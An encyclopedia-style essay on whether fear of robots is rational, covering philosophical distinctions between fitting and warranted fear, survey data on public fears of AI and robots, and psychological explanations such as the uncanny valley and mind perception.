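# Fear of Robots: Psychological Explanation, Rational Concern and the Case for Robot Ethics

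## What it means for a fear of robots to be rational

A robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world. Driverless cars and many warehouse machines are robots, and so are the few that look like people. Many people say they fear robots. Psychologists study what causes this fear, while philosophers and lawyers ask whether it is a mistake. Robot ethics is the study of how people should design, use and treat robots, and of how robots should behave. The answer matters to this field too, because a groundless fear would be an odd basis for it.

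Fear presents something as dangerous and prompts protective action. Even if psychologists would predict fear of robots from how people tend to react to machines that are new to them or look almost human, that alone does not show whether people are right to be afraid.

### Explaining a fear and justifying it

Part of the trouble is that calling fear of robots "likely" can mean two things, neither of which is about whether the fear is justified. It may mean that the fear is to be expected, because many people will be uneasy around an unfamiliar machine. Or it may mean that a particular explanation of the fear is probably true, such as that people grew up on films about killer robots. These claims are independent, since people can reliably predict a fear without knowing its cause, and can find the probable cause of a fear that nobody predicted.

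The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives two examples of fear. A hiker meets a grizzly bear on the path and is terrified. The terror is predictable, a biologist could probably explain it, and the bear is dangerous. Fear of flying is also common and predictable, and presumably has a good psychological explanation, but plane accidents are extremely rare. Since predictability and explanation don't distinguish the two fears, something else must make the first rational and the second not.

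The difference lies in reasons. An explanation of a fear is an account of what causes people to have it. A justification consists of the reasons, if any, that make it right to have it. Emotions allow for both, which sets them apart from mere sensations: an angry man can point to the insulting tone that provoked him, but nobody can justify the taste of chocolate. In the case of fear, the thing to point to is danger. Philosophers call danger the "formal object" of fear, meaning the property that a person implicitly ascribes to a thing by being afraid of it. The bear or the robot is the "particular object", the thing the person is afraid of. So the question whether a fear of robots is justified is at least partly a question about robots, and facts about frightened people will not settle it alone. (A debunking argument, which holds that an attitude deserves no trust because its cause has nothing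 to do with its truth, needs a premise about that connection as well as a cause.)

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have built a theory of value around the difference between eliciting an emotion and meriting it. *Rational Sentimentalism* (Olson, 2023), a review of their book of the same name, explains that on their view a fearsome thing is one that merits fear, whether or not anyone fears it. They still give human nature a role, because a concern can help support an emotion's claim to be fitting if it is "deep" and "wide". A deep concern is one people could not get rid of, or could only at great cost, and a wide one shows up in many other commitments and habits of mind. Olson worries that xenophobia, the human tendency to fear or be hostile to outsiders, might pass this test. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, however universal,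 and the same must apply to the fear of robots. Even if every human being feared robots and no one could stop, we could still ask whether robots merit fear.

### Fitting, warranted, proportionate and useful fear

"Is this fear rational?" runs several questions together, and a fear can do well on one and badly on another.

A fear is fitting when its object is actually dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion gives the example of a swimmer who is afraid of a shark alongside her. Whether her fear is fitting depends on whether the shark is dangerous, not on what she knows about it. Many philosophers, including Ronald de Sousa and Christine Tappolet, treat fit as a kind of accuracy, so an emotion is fitting when it represents its object correctly.

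A fear is warranted if it is supported by the person's evidence, whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the shark is a lifelike replica that marine biologists are steering by remote control. The swimmer is in no danger, but she has every reason to think she is, so her fear is warranted without being fitting. Not everyone distinguishes the two terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives "fitting", "rational" and "warranted" as alternative terms, so readers have to check which sense each author means.

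A fear is proportionate when its strength matches the danger. Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, makes proportion a condition of fit and argues that accuracy alone cannot account for it. He imagines Tony, whose fear correctly represents something as mildly dangerous but is still excessive, because he can attend to nothing else and is desperate to get away. D'Arms replies, on behalf of the accuracy view, that feeling, attention and motivation together do the representing, so a frantic reaction already represents its object as very dangerous. Tony overreacts on either view, and it is simplest to use "fitting" only for whether there is a danger at all and to ask about strength separately.

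Fear can also be useful, meaning that it leads people to act in ways that serve their interests. An emotion can be useful even when it doesn't fit the facts. In the encyclopedia's example, a customer who has lost his receipt shouts angrily at a blameless shop clerk and gets his refund. His anger serves his interests, although nobody has wronged him and he has no evidence that anybody has. Fear of a real danger can also be harmful, as when someone in a burning house panics, ignores the fireman's directions, runs into the one part of the building without an exit and dies.

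People often confuse the last of these questions with the first. D'Arms and Jacobson call one version of this mistake the "moralistic fallacy", which is concluding that an emotion does not fit its object because it would be morally bad to feel it. In *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, an interview with Scarantino (2016), D'Arms gives the example of a person who has to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound. For the soldier's sake, the person had better not feel disgust, but the wound is still disgusting. An emotion can also be in your interest without fitting its object. Mason points out that if a demon threatens to torture you unless you feel ashamed of something innocent, shame would be good for you but still would not fit. Similarly, if the residents of a nursing home are afraid of a robot that lifts them out of bed, and their fear makes life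 harder for the nurses, that is a reason to wish the residents were calmer, but not a reason to think the robot will not drop someone. If a campaigner finds that fear of robots wins votes for a safety law, that does not show that robots are dangerous.

All this depends on what counts as dangerous. D'Arms notes that people can choke on cherries, but hardly anyone would call eating them dangerous. A harm has to be bad enough and likely enough to count as a danger, and we can't find that threshold by measurement. He imagines a rational alien without emotions who understands harms and probabilities but cannot see why humans call only those risks above a certain level "dangers". D'Arms answers that the threshold is where fear becomes appropriate. Two parents may agree about how often heading a football causes concussion and still disagree about whether it is dangerous for children. On his account,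 they disagree about whether it merits fear. Two people looking at the same injury figures for a warehouse robot could disagree in the same way.

Olson objects that D'Arms and Jacobson's book leaves unclear what fittingness is and how anyone comes to know what is fitting. This seems fair, but it matters mainly in borderline cases, and a machine that can break a skull and does not stop for people is dangerous by anyone's threshold.

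### Three workers and a robot arm

A fear of robots can meet one of these standards and fail another. In an imaginary case, a company installs two robot arms of the same new model, one in the north hall of its warehouse and one in the south hall. Each arm has a sensor that should halt it when a person steps within reach, but only the sensor in the north hall is faulty.

Ruth works in the north hall and is afraid of the robot arm there. She has read a maintenance report that says it failed to stop for a test dummy. Owen works beside the same arm and is also afraid of it, but he has not read the report or seen the arm move. He has only seen films in which robots turn on people. Dilip works in the south hall. He has read a report that attributes the fault to the robot arm in his hall because a technician copied down the wrong serial number, and he has no way of knowing about the mistake.

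| Worker | Source of the fear | Is the arm dangerous? | Fitting? | Warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Accurate report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owen | Films | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dilip | Misleading report | No | No | Yes |

Owen's fear matches a real danger by luck. If he had worked in the south hall, he would have been just as afraid, with nothing to fear. If he had watched a heavy arm swinging at head height with no fence around it, he would have had evidence of his own, and the films would matter much less. Dilip is in no danger from the arm, but he has made no mistake in reasoning, so it would be unfair to call him irrational. The remaining combination occurs if engineers replace the north sensor overnight and tell nobody. Owen's fear the next morning is then neither fitting nor warranted, although it feels to him exactly as it did the day before.

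A fear's strength and usefulness don't depend on where it falls in the table. Ruth might keep out of the arm's reach and demand a repair, or she might refuse to enter any building that contains a robot, but only the milder reaction is in proportion to her evidence. Owen's unwarranted fear could save his life by keeping him at a distance. Dilip could be injured if his warranted fear makes him back away from a harmless arm into the path of a forklift.

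A psychologist could explain all three fears, so the fact that a fear has a psychological explanation does not distinguish between them. The explanation of Ruth's fear would mention the report, which is also her evidence, so its cause and justification largely coincide, unlike those of Owen's fear. Distinguishing between the fears requires testing the sensors and finding out what each worker had reason to believe. The public presumably includes people like Ruth, Owen and Dilip, and many people's fear of robots probably has something in common with all three.

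D'Arms distinguishes regulating an emotion because doing so is useful, for instance to feel better or get along with colleagues, from regulating it so that one feels it only towards things that merit it. If the company taught Dilip breathing exercises, that would be the first kind. Showing him the right serial number would be the second, because it gives him a reason to stop being afraid. If he accepts the correction and is still afraid, his fear has become what philosophers call recalcitrant, meaning that it persists against his own belief, as fear of flying often does in people who know the accident figures.

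### Fear and concern

Concern is the judgement that a possible harm deserves attention, and a person can make it without feeling fear. The engineer who tests the north sensor may be calm, but she thinks that the arm could hurt someone and that the test is worth spending an afternoon on. D'Arms's emotionless alien could presumably reach the same conclusion.

Fear involves motivation as well as judgment. On D'Arms and Jacobson's theory, its goal is to avoid a threat, and it pushes a person to do so in some direct and urgent way, such as fleeing, freezing, or kicking and shouting. Fear also takes hold of attention. This helps when the threat is a bear, because a hiker who stops to decide which features of the scene are irrelevant is unlikely to escape, but it helps less when someone has to compare a robot arm with forklifts, the loading dock and other less dramatic hazards. Fear can still lead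 to rational concern. The philosopher Michael Brady argues that emotions can improve understanding because they prompt us to find out whether they fit the situation. For example, a guest who is afraid of giving a wedding toast may start to ask whether the situation is truly dangerous. A frightened worker may likewise look for the maintenance report and end up with a concern that outlasts the fear.

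Concerns about technology can be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes them as a typical response to new technology and gives past examples. People worried that trains were too fast for souls, which now seems quaint, and that the telephone would destroy personal communication, which was wrong. They were right that digital cameras would ruin the makers of photographic film, which was only moderately important, and that cars would kill children, which was very important. All of these worries were predictable, so predictability did not help show which were correct or important.

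### Robots, artificial agents and robot ethics

People often say "robot" when they mean any artificial agent, which is a made system, whether robot or software, that chooses actions without step-by-step human direction. A program that decides on loan applications is an artificial agent with no body. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, describes robots as the physically embodied counterpart of software AIs. It adds that people generally still supervise "autonomous" systems and can step in, even where the system makes the low-level decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI and robotics also counts as robots industrial machines that follow a fixed script with hardly any sensory input, though these do not choose actions in the sense used here.

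The distinction affects what a fear is about. The same entry suggests that robots probably cause more public concern, while AI systems are more likely to have the greater impact on humanity. If so, some people may fear the wrong thing, picturing a metal body when what could harm them is a program. Evidence that robots are safe would then not show that artificial agents in general are safe, and a disaster caused by software would not by itself justify a fear of robots.

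Winfield and colleagues divide robot ethics, together with AI ethics in general, into two main branches. By far the larger concerns how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave to limit the harm from bad design, unsuitable use or misuse. The smaller, usually called machine ethics, concerns how the machines themselves behave. Philosophers in this branch ask whether a machine could be ethical and by which ethics, and engineers try to build one. The definition of the field also includes how people ought to treat robots. A danger raises an ethical problem in the encyclopedia entry's strict sense only when we do not readily know what the right thing to do is. By that standard, the faulty sensor in the north hall is a repair job, while deciding whether the company may run an arm that works as designed but will still injure someone every few years is an ethical problem.

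Some scholars attribute the fear of robots to the way people react to anything new or almost human, which leaves open whether the fear is warranted. Andrew Keane Woods regards much of it as a harmful bias, which he calls robophobia and extends to distrust of algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. Others hold that the reaction many people dismiss as technophobia, a fear or dislike of technology usually assumed to be irrational, is a reasonable response to real dangers. Scholars disagree about whether a good explanation of the fear would discredit it, and about how much harm robots and other artificial agents do. Some also argue that concern alone is enough to make robot ethics urgent, so a person could accept the case for it without being afraid or expecting a disaster.

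## How many people fear robots, and what they fear

Between a quarter and a half of American adults, depending on the question, tell pollsters they are afraid of robots or of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence. Most recent polls ask about AI in general, so the evidence about robots specifically is older and more limited. Ruth, Owen and Dilip would all say they are afraid, but because pollsters rarely ask for reasons, the results would not show whose robot arm was faulty.

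### How researchers measure the fear

A widely cited figure comes from Liang and Lee, who published their study in 2017. They used data on 1,541 people from the Chapman Survey of American Fears, a yearly poll in which Chapman University in California asks a representative sample of adults how afraid they are of a long list of things. Liang and Lee picked out four items and treated them as a scale of "fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence":

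- "Robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions"
- "Robots replacing people in the work-force"
- "Artificial intelligence"
- "People trusting artificial intelligence to do work"

Respondents rated each item from 1 ("not afraid") to 4 ("very afraid"). Liang and Lee then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and about 26% of respondents fell into a group with heightened fear. This figure is not the share who chose "afraid" for any one item.

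The number of people counted as fearing robots depends on how researchers define that fear. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their* (2017) describes research by McClure, who classed more than a third of his participants as "technophobes", people who fear robots, AI and new technology that they don't understand.

Liang and Lee found that fear of robots varied with demographic characteristics and exposure to science fiction, and that people who had it also tended to fear drones, loneliness and unemployment. McClure's technophobes were much more likely than others to fear losing their jobs to technology and to have anxiety-related mental health problems. The link with anxiety is hard to interpret, since anxious people may be more likely to report fear of anything a survey lists.

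Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski argue in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) that Liang and Lee's measure is too coarse. Of its four items, one covers AI in general, one covers only jobs, and two cover particular things a machine might do or people might let it do, so a high total does not show what someone fears. Two items also mention robots and two mention AI, and respondents may not distinguish between them. *Scary Robots*, by Cave and Coughlan, reports a representative British survey in which 42% of people could give a plausible definition of AI, while 25% thought it meant robots.

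Kieslich and colleagues also think researchers should measure how threatening people find AI, a judgment that comes before fear. If a bank uses AI to decide on loans, for example, an applicant is probably not afraid of the computer, but she considers how likely a rejection is and how much it would hurt her. She becomes afraid if the threat looks serious and she sees no way of coping with it. They therefore asked people to rate the threat from an application of AI, and asked separately how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt. The threat rating is closer to concern than to fear.

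Their scale distinguishes four things AI can do: recognise something, predict how it will develop, recommend an action, and decide on the action itself. In autumn 2019 they randomly assigned 891 people in Germany to questions about loans, hiring or medical treatment. Each person rated twelve statements, three per function, from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening"). Averaging the three statements gives these scores:

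| What the AI does | Loans | Hiring | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Predicts | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Recommends | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Decides | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

People hardly minded AI that detects a disease, but they found AI that chooses the treatment almost as threatening as AI that decides who gets a loan. Liang and Lee's four items could not have shown this difference. The threat ratings also predicted how much fear people reported, as Kieslich and colleagues expected. Their participants were volunteers from an online panel, and 82% had the highest German school-leaving certificate, so the averages may not hold for Germans in general. The differences within the table are more trustworthy, because participants were randomly assigned to a use of AI and each rated all four functions.

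The new scale is more precise partly because it leaves out robots. Kieslich and colleagues asked only about AI, reasoning that much autonomous behaviour needs no moving machine. That is reasonable for loan decisions, but the scale as they tested it does not measure fear of being hit by a robot arm.

Psychologists often measure attitudes toward robots themselves with the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Tatsuya Nomura and his colleagues developed in Japan. People mark how far they agree with 14 statements about interacting with robots, the influence of robots on society, and robots with emotions. Because the scale measures attitudes, someone can get a high score without being afraid. For example, the statements about emotions are favourable, such as that it would be comforting to be with a robot that has feelings, and a person who merely doubts this gets a higher score.

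### What recent surveys found

Chapman University released its twelfth survey of Americans' fears in October 2026. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% of respondents feared that AI would harm the political process and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that more people had these fears than were afraid of cyberterrorism, climate change or running short of money. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, 1,221 US adults answered online between 7 and 21 April, and the percentages combine "afraid" with "very afraid".

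The two AI fears ranked third and seventh. Corrupt government officials ranked first, at 61.1%, and American involvement in another world war ranked second, at 58%. The margin of error is 3.79 percentage points, so the order from third to tenth is largely uncertain.

Liang and Lee took their items from the Chapman University survey years earlier, so Popular Science is wrong that Chapman had never asked about AI before. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 46.8% of respondents were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. In *Wave 11* (2025), the figure was 49.2%, which was 17th in Chapman's ranking that year.

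The jump from 17th place to the top ten therefore looks more dramatic than it is. The share who feared for the economy in 2026 (49.7%) was barely higher than the share who feared for jobs in 2025 (49.2%), although the questions differ. Several other fears became less common. Fear of corrupt officials fell from 69.1% to 61.1%, and fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill fell from 58.9% to 51.8%. On the 2025 list, 51.9% would have ranked only 13th, and 49.7% would have ranked 17th. Some of the general decline may be due to a change of polling firm, since Chapman University (2025) used SSRS and NORC at the University of Chicago conducted the 2026 interviews. The survey is decent evidence that about half of American adults will say they fear some effect of AI, but weak evidence that this share has recently risen sharply.

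Pollsters get a similar share when they ask about concern. In late June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. A year earlier the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%, so opinion barely moved. None of Pew's answer options mentions fear, and someone who was only mildly concerned and not at all excited could choose "more concerned than excited".

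*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports results from AIMS, a representative survey of US adults about AI, morality and sentience. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI (AI that can have good and bad experiences). People felt more threatened by AI than in 2021, but they also had more moral concern for it, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Some supporters of a ban may worry about what people would do to a sentient machine, rather than fear it.

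Answers from outside the United States are more mixed. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria, who described their feelings about AI in their own words. Most of the feelings fell into the four groups named in the title, and one answer could belong to several, as when somebody called AI both helpful and a concern. The respondents came from online panels, which in Brazil, India and Nigeria are not representative of the general population.

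Kelley and colleagues also cite a large European survey from 2017 in which 61% of people had a positive view of robots and AI, while 88% wanted them carefully managed. These answers are compatible, since a person can like a technology and still want rules for it. European attitudes towards robots may have been growing more negative, though. Kieslich and colleagues cite work by Gnambs and Appel that found this trend in the European Union.

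### What an answer of "afraid" records

A person can tell a pollster that they are "very afraid" of AI without feeling any fear. They may be calmly worried about elections, dislike chatbots, or want the government to regulate technology companies, and "afraid" may be the closest answer available. The Chapman survey has no option for people who think AI is a serious problem but aren't frightened, so it probably counts a good deal of concern as fear.

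Economists sometimes use "fear" to mean a belief. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh measured American workers' fear of automation by asking how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to robots or AI. A worker who answers "90%" may be terrified, or she may be unworried because she is retiring next year. Golin and Rauh found that this perceived risk affects workers' intentions to join a union and their support for redistribution, so the answers clearly reflect something that matters to people, though it may not be fear.

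Answers also depend on what pollsters ask people to imagine. Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017) reported a poll in which 85% of respondents favoured using robots for dirty or dangerous jobs. The same poll could have supported the opposite headline, since 87% wanted a human in the driver's seat of a driverless car in case of an emergency, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted to limit how many jobs machines could take over.

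Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues (2019), in *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots*, studied what people write about robots when no pollster is asking. They scored about 38,000 Twitter posts, most of them from mid-2018, by the positive and negative words in them, and sorted the posts into six clusters. Only one cluster, containing 10% of the posts, was negative. This is a useful check on the polls, but it has its own bias, because people who post about robots are often enthusiasts or have something to sell. Counting words is also a crude way to detect fear. For example, the method counted a post that mentions a "happy robot" as positive.

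### What people are afraid of

Job loss is the fear people report most consistently, but many of them may not be thinking of their own jobs. In Chapman's 2025 survey, 49.2% were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, while 44.6% were afraid of being unemployed. In 2024 the gap was much wider, at 46.8% and 30.1%. A retired teacher, for example, might fear what mass unemployment would do to her town or her grandchildren.

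Fear of **surveillance** is about as common when pollsters ask about it. In the 2025 survey, 52.7% feared government tracking of personal data and 50.7% feared corporate tracking, both slightly more than feared AI in the workforce. Neither question mentioned AI or robots, so respondents may have been thinking of phones and credit cards. Kelley and colleagues did ask about AI, and they identify privacy and job loss as the main concerns in the eight countries they surveyed.

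**Physical injury** comes up mostly in questions about machines that move. In the poll that Axios reported, 30% expected driverless cars to cause more deaths. Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017) reports that a 2017 survey for the Royal Society found people more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. This may be because a car can run you over, or because people expect to encounter cars and household devices themselves but expect the police to use crime prediction on somebody else.

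**Loss of control** can mean that a machine makes a decision a person ought to make, or that machines escape human control altogether. The German ratings suggest that the first fear is widespread, since AI that decides scored highest in all three areas. Liang and Lee's item about robots that "make their own decisions and take their own actions" could elicit either fear, so someone afraid of an automated loan refusal may give the same answer as someone afraid of a robot uprising.

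**Loss of human contact** matters most in work that people value partly because another person does it. Javaheri and colleagues cite a study in which Europeans were very positive about robots in manufacturing but much less so about robots in healthcare and childcare. An international team later asked 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations (doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist). In most countries, people feared AI judges most and AI journalists least. The team thinks people have got used to AI in warehouses and on customer service lines, and that their fears have moved to occupations that seem like they should be reserved for humans. Fear of an AI judge is presumably also fear of an unfair verdict, not only of losing human contact.

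Chapman's top AI fear of 2026, harm to the political process, does not fit well under any of these headings and need not involve a robot in the strict sense. The figures come from different questions in different years, so they support only a rough ranking, with jobs and privacy near the top.

### People who have worked with robots

Most people who answer these polls have probably never worked beside a robot. To learn what people with that experience fear, researchers in Finland recruited 391 employees, mostly in Britain and the United States, who had used physical robots at work for more than a trial. The machines included packaging, laboratory and service robots. The employees described their fears in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers and counted how often each kind of fear came up.

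Employees most often mentioned job loss and changes to job roles, with 165 mentions. The rest of the list differs from the polls. Unreliability came second with 94 mentions, and safety, which included hacking and loss of privacy as well as injury, came third with 61. Poor or unethical decisions had 45 mentions and loss of human contact had 44. Another 33 mentions concerned extra work and costs, and one employee expected to end up "babysitting the robot". Robot takeover had 31, though some of those employees meant a takeover of the job market. Hardly anyone complained that robots looked too human.

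The employees share the public's main fear, but many of their other fears are about machines that don't work properly. Some said these fears came from experience, including one who had found even a simple floor cleaner extremely unreliable. The public may have the same fears, since general polls seldom offer "it will break down and I'll have to fix it" as an option. Still, a person who has watched a robot fail has the kind of evidence that Ruth had and Owen lacked.

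Of the study's 391 employees, 326 reported at least one fear, but they were asked "what kinds of fears" they had about working with robots in future, which invites people to come up with some. The study doesn't show whether experience makes people more or less afraid. In Chapman's 2026 results, 46% of people who used AI at least once a week were afraid of its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who fear it may avoid it, and a single survey can't separate the two.

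## Psychological explanations of the fear

Many people would probably fear robots even if every robot were perfectly safe. Psychologists have identified several causes of unease that don't require anyone to have been hurt. People are wary of technology that is new to them, of things that look almost human, and of machines that seem to feel or to act on their own. Several causes can act at once, since a single robot can be new, humanlike and familiar from a horror film.

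### New and dreaded technologies

In the 1970s, psychologists including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic began asking people to rate hazards such as nuclear power and commercial aviation. As *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, one way to assess a risk is to combine the probability of each bad outcome with how bad it would be. Those numbers are often hard to get, so researchers using the "psychometric" approach ask people how threatening they find the consequences.

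Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews research on how people rate risks and describes two main factors behind their ratings. "Dread" combines a gut feeling of horror with the belief that a hazard is uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. These factors can make people's judgments differ from the casualty figures. In one comparison, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

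Robots could plausibly score high on both factors. People can't see a robot making a decision, most have little experience of robots, and they have seen robots cause catastrophes in films. A warehouse worker might therefore find a new robot arm more threatening than a forklift, even if forklifts had injured far more of her colleagues.

When researchers repeated the original study with US residents almost forty years later, the same two factors, dread and unknown risk, appeared again, and dread mattered more than before. But *Public health crisis as a stress test*, a study of Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, found that nine standard measures did not always group into these two factors. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the method itself is misleading, that researchers got the same results repeatedly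 because they kept using it, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. It also questions the assumption that experts are objective and only the public is swayed by feelings. If that assumption is wrong, we can't infer that people are wrong about a technology just because experts rate it as less risky.

Novelty may also explain why alarm about technology keeps coming back. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) compares worries about smartphones and social media with earlier worries about novels, comic books and radio. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, a habit she compared to chronic alcoholism. Many parents today would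 rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People worry about a new technology, often because they assume that it will transform society and that nobody can steer it. Politicians take up the worry, which lets them look protective, and turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology, and they work too slowly to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

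If robots are going through the same cycle, we should expect alarm now and indifference in a few decades. In *Why are humans scared of robots?*, Blair reports a similar comparison by Nomura, who helped develop the attitude scale for robots. Nomura says that people were once nervous about telephones and that nobody is afraid of them now.

However, Orben's cases mostly concern media and young people, and robots, unlike radios, can physically injure people. Her account also doesn't imply that fading alarm proves a technology safe, since people stop worrying when something newer distracts them, not when scientists have ruled out harm. She thinks someone will eventually invent a technology that really is harmful, and she wants better research partly so that people can identify it quickly. Familiarity also doesn't seem to remove every fear of robots, judging by the Finnish employees who had worked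 with them.

### Machines that look almost human

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, but are repelled by almost human ones. The repulsion goes away if the likeness becomes good enough. Mori called this dip in a graph of liking against human likeness the "uncanny valley". An industrial arm is low on the slope before the valley, a toy robot with a friendly face is higher up, and an android with lifelike skin and slightly wrong eyes might be at the bottom of the valley.

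Psychologists disagree about why almost human robots make people uneasy. An almost human face may remind people of a corpse or a sick person, and the unease could then be a side effect of a tendency that helps them avoid disease. Alternatively, people may find conflicting cues unpleasant, as when a realistic face moves jerkily. Under either explanation, the unease does not depend on whether the robot can harm anyone.

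Maya Mathur and David Reichling tested Mori's idea with pictures of 80 real robot faces found through internet searches. They asked people how likeable each face was, and liking dipped for faces that were nearly human, as Mori had predicted. They also measured trust with an investment game, in which the amount of money players risked showed how much they trusted the robot. The valley appeared in trust too, but it depended more on context. People took longest to classify the faces deepest in the valley as human or mechanical, but this confusion did not account for their dislike.

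In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to robots beyond the uncanny valley, which look fully human. They showed 204 people a picture of either an imperfectly humanlike robot or a human, and told some of those who saw the human that it was an advanced robot. People expected to feel more comfortable with the supposedly perfect robot than with the imperfect one, but less comfortable than with a human. Appearance can't explain why they expected to feel less comfortable with the perfect robot than with the human, since the pictures were the same.

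The uncanny valley explains well why people dislike certain androids, but it doesn't explain much of the fear of robots. Finding something eerie is different from thinking it will hurt you. Warehouse arms and driverless cars can also cause fear, though they look nothing like people, and changing a robot's appearance is unlikely to reassure a worker who is afraid of losing her job to it.

### Machines that seem to have minds

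The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner suspected that a robot's humanlike face is unnerving because it makes people think the robot has a mind. They showed some participants the wiring and electrical components of a robot called Kaspar, and showed others its humanlike face. Blair reports that those who saw the face thought Kaspar more likely to have feelings and found it more unnerving.

A face could be unnerving for other reasons, so Gray and Wegner also asked people about a computer without one. People found the computer more unnerving when told it could feel than when told it could plan and act. A description of a person who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear also disturbed them. People seem to expect humans to have feelings and machines to lack them, and to become uneasy when either expectation is wrong. This unease has no obvious connection to danger, since the ability to enjoy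 music would not make a robot more likely to drop a patient.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated sentience, the capacity to feel, from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. In four experiments, they described a fictional AI assistant called Corion to 2,702 American adults. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, and did so when a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature. It then gave up its maths calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until somebody needed a new calculation. In the versions about sentience, Corion either felt intense pleasure at the breeze or felt nothing. Participants then rated how far they agreed with various statements, for example that robots and AIs may harm future generations.

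Three of the experiments varied autonomy, and in all three the people who read about an autonomous Corion thought AI was more harmful. Three experiments varied sentience, but describing Corion as sentient made AI seem more harmful in only one, where participants had read nothing about Corion's autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that these participants assumed a machine with feelings would also act independently. That seems plausible, because people rated Corion as much more autonomous when it was described as sentient.

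The effects on perceived harm were small. In the first experiment, the description raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from about 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but perceived harm by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, the effect of autonomy was barely statistically significant. Reading about an autonomous Corion also made people think that robots and AIs deserve better treatment, and it didn't make them more likely to support bans on advanced AI, so the description did not simply frighten them. Corion was an AI assistant in a story, and people might react more strongly to a machine that can move around the room.

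These results are compatible with Gray and Wegner's because the two teams measured different reactions. Gray and Wegner asked whether a particular machine was unnerving, while Pauketat and colleagues asked whether robots and AIs in general would do harm. Perceived feelings seem to matter more for unease about a particular machine, and perceived autonomy for the expectation of harm, which is closer to what most surveys of the fear of robots measure.

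### Human distinctiveness and the comparison with Japan

Many people think humans are special, and a machine that talks or reasons as well as they do can seem to threaten that belief. Psychologists call this a symbolic threat, as opposed to a realistic threat to people's jobs, resources or safety. A harmless machine can be a symbolic threat, as when a chess player feels diminished by a program that beats him.

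In 2017 Jakub Złotowski and colleagues reported that people saw robots as a greater threat to human identity and uniqueness if they believed the robots were autonomous. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots in general and were more willing to halt robotics research. But as Pauketat and colleagues note, autonomy also made robots seem more threatening to safety and resources. People may have opposed the research because they wanted humans to remain special, because they thought the robots might hurt someone, or both.

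De Freitas and colleagues come closer to isolating the symbolic threat, because they asked people to imagine robots that are indistinguishable from humans in appearance and mind. If people judged robots only by their abilities, they should treat such a robot much like a human. Over six studies, people were reluctant to do so, a reluctance the researchers call "anti-robot speciesism". Because the robots were not biological, people denied them qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, and this made people less comfortable with them. In one study, people who read that robots worked in hazardous environments became less willing to believe that the robots could understand harm, and less concerned about them. De Freitas and colleagues think people do this to avoid guilt, much as they play down the minds of animals they eat.

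In another of the studies, people were more comfortable with the robots when told to think of them as capable of consciousness, although they still worried about human distinctiveness. One might expect the opposite from Gray and Wegner's experiments. Perhaps people find a mind unsettling in an obvious machine but reassuring in a robot that looks exactly like a person.

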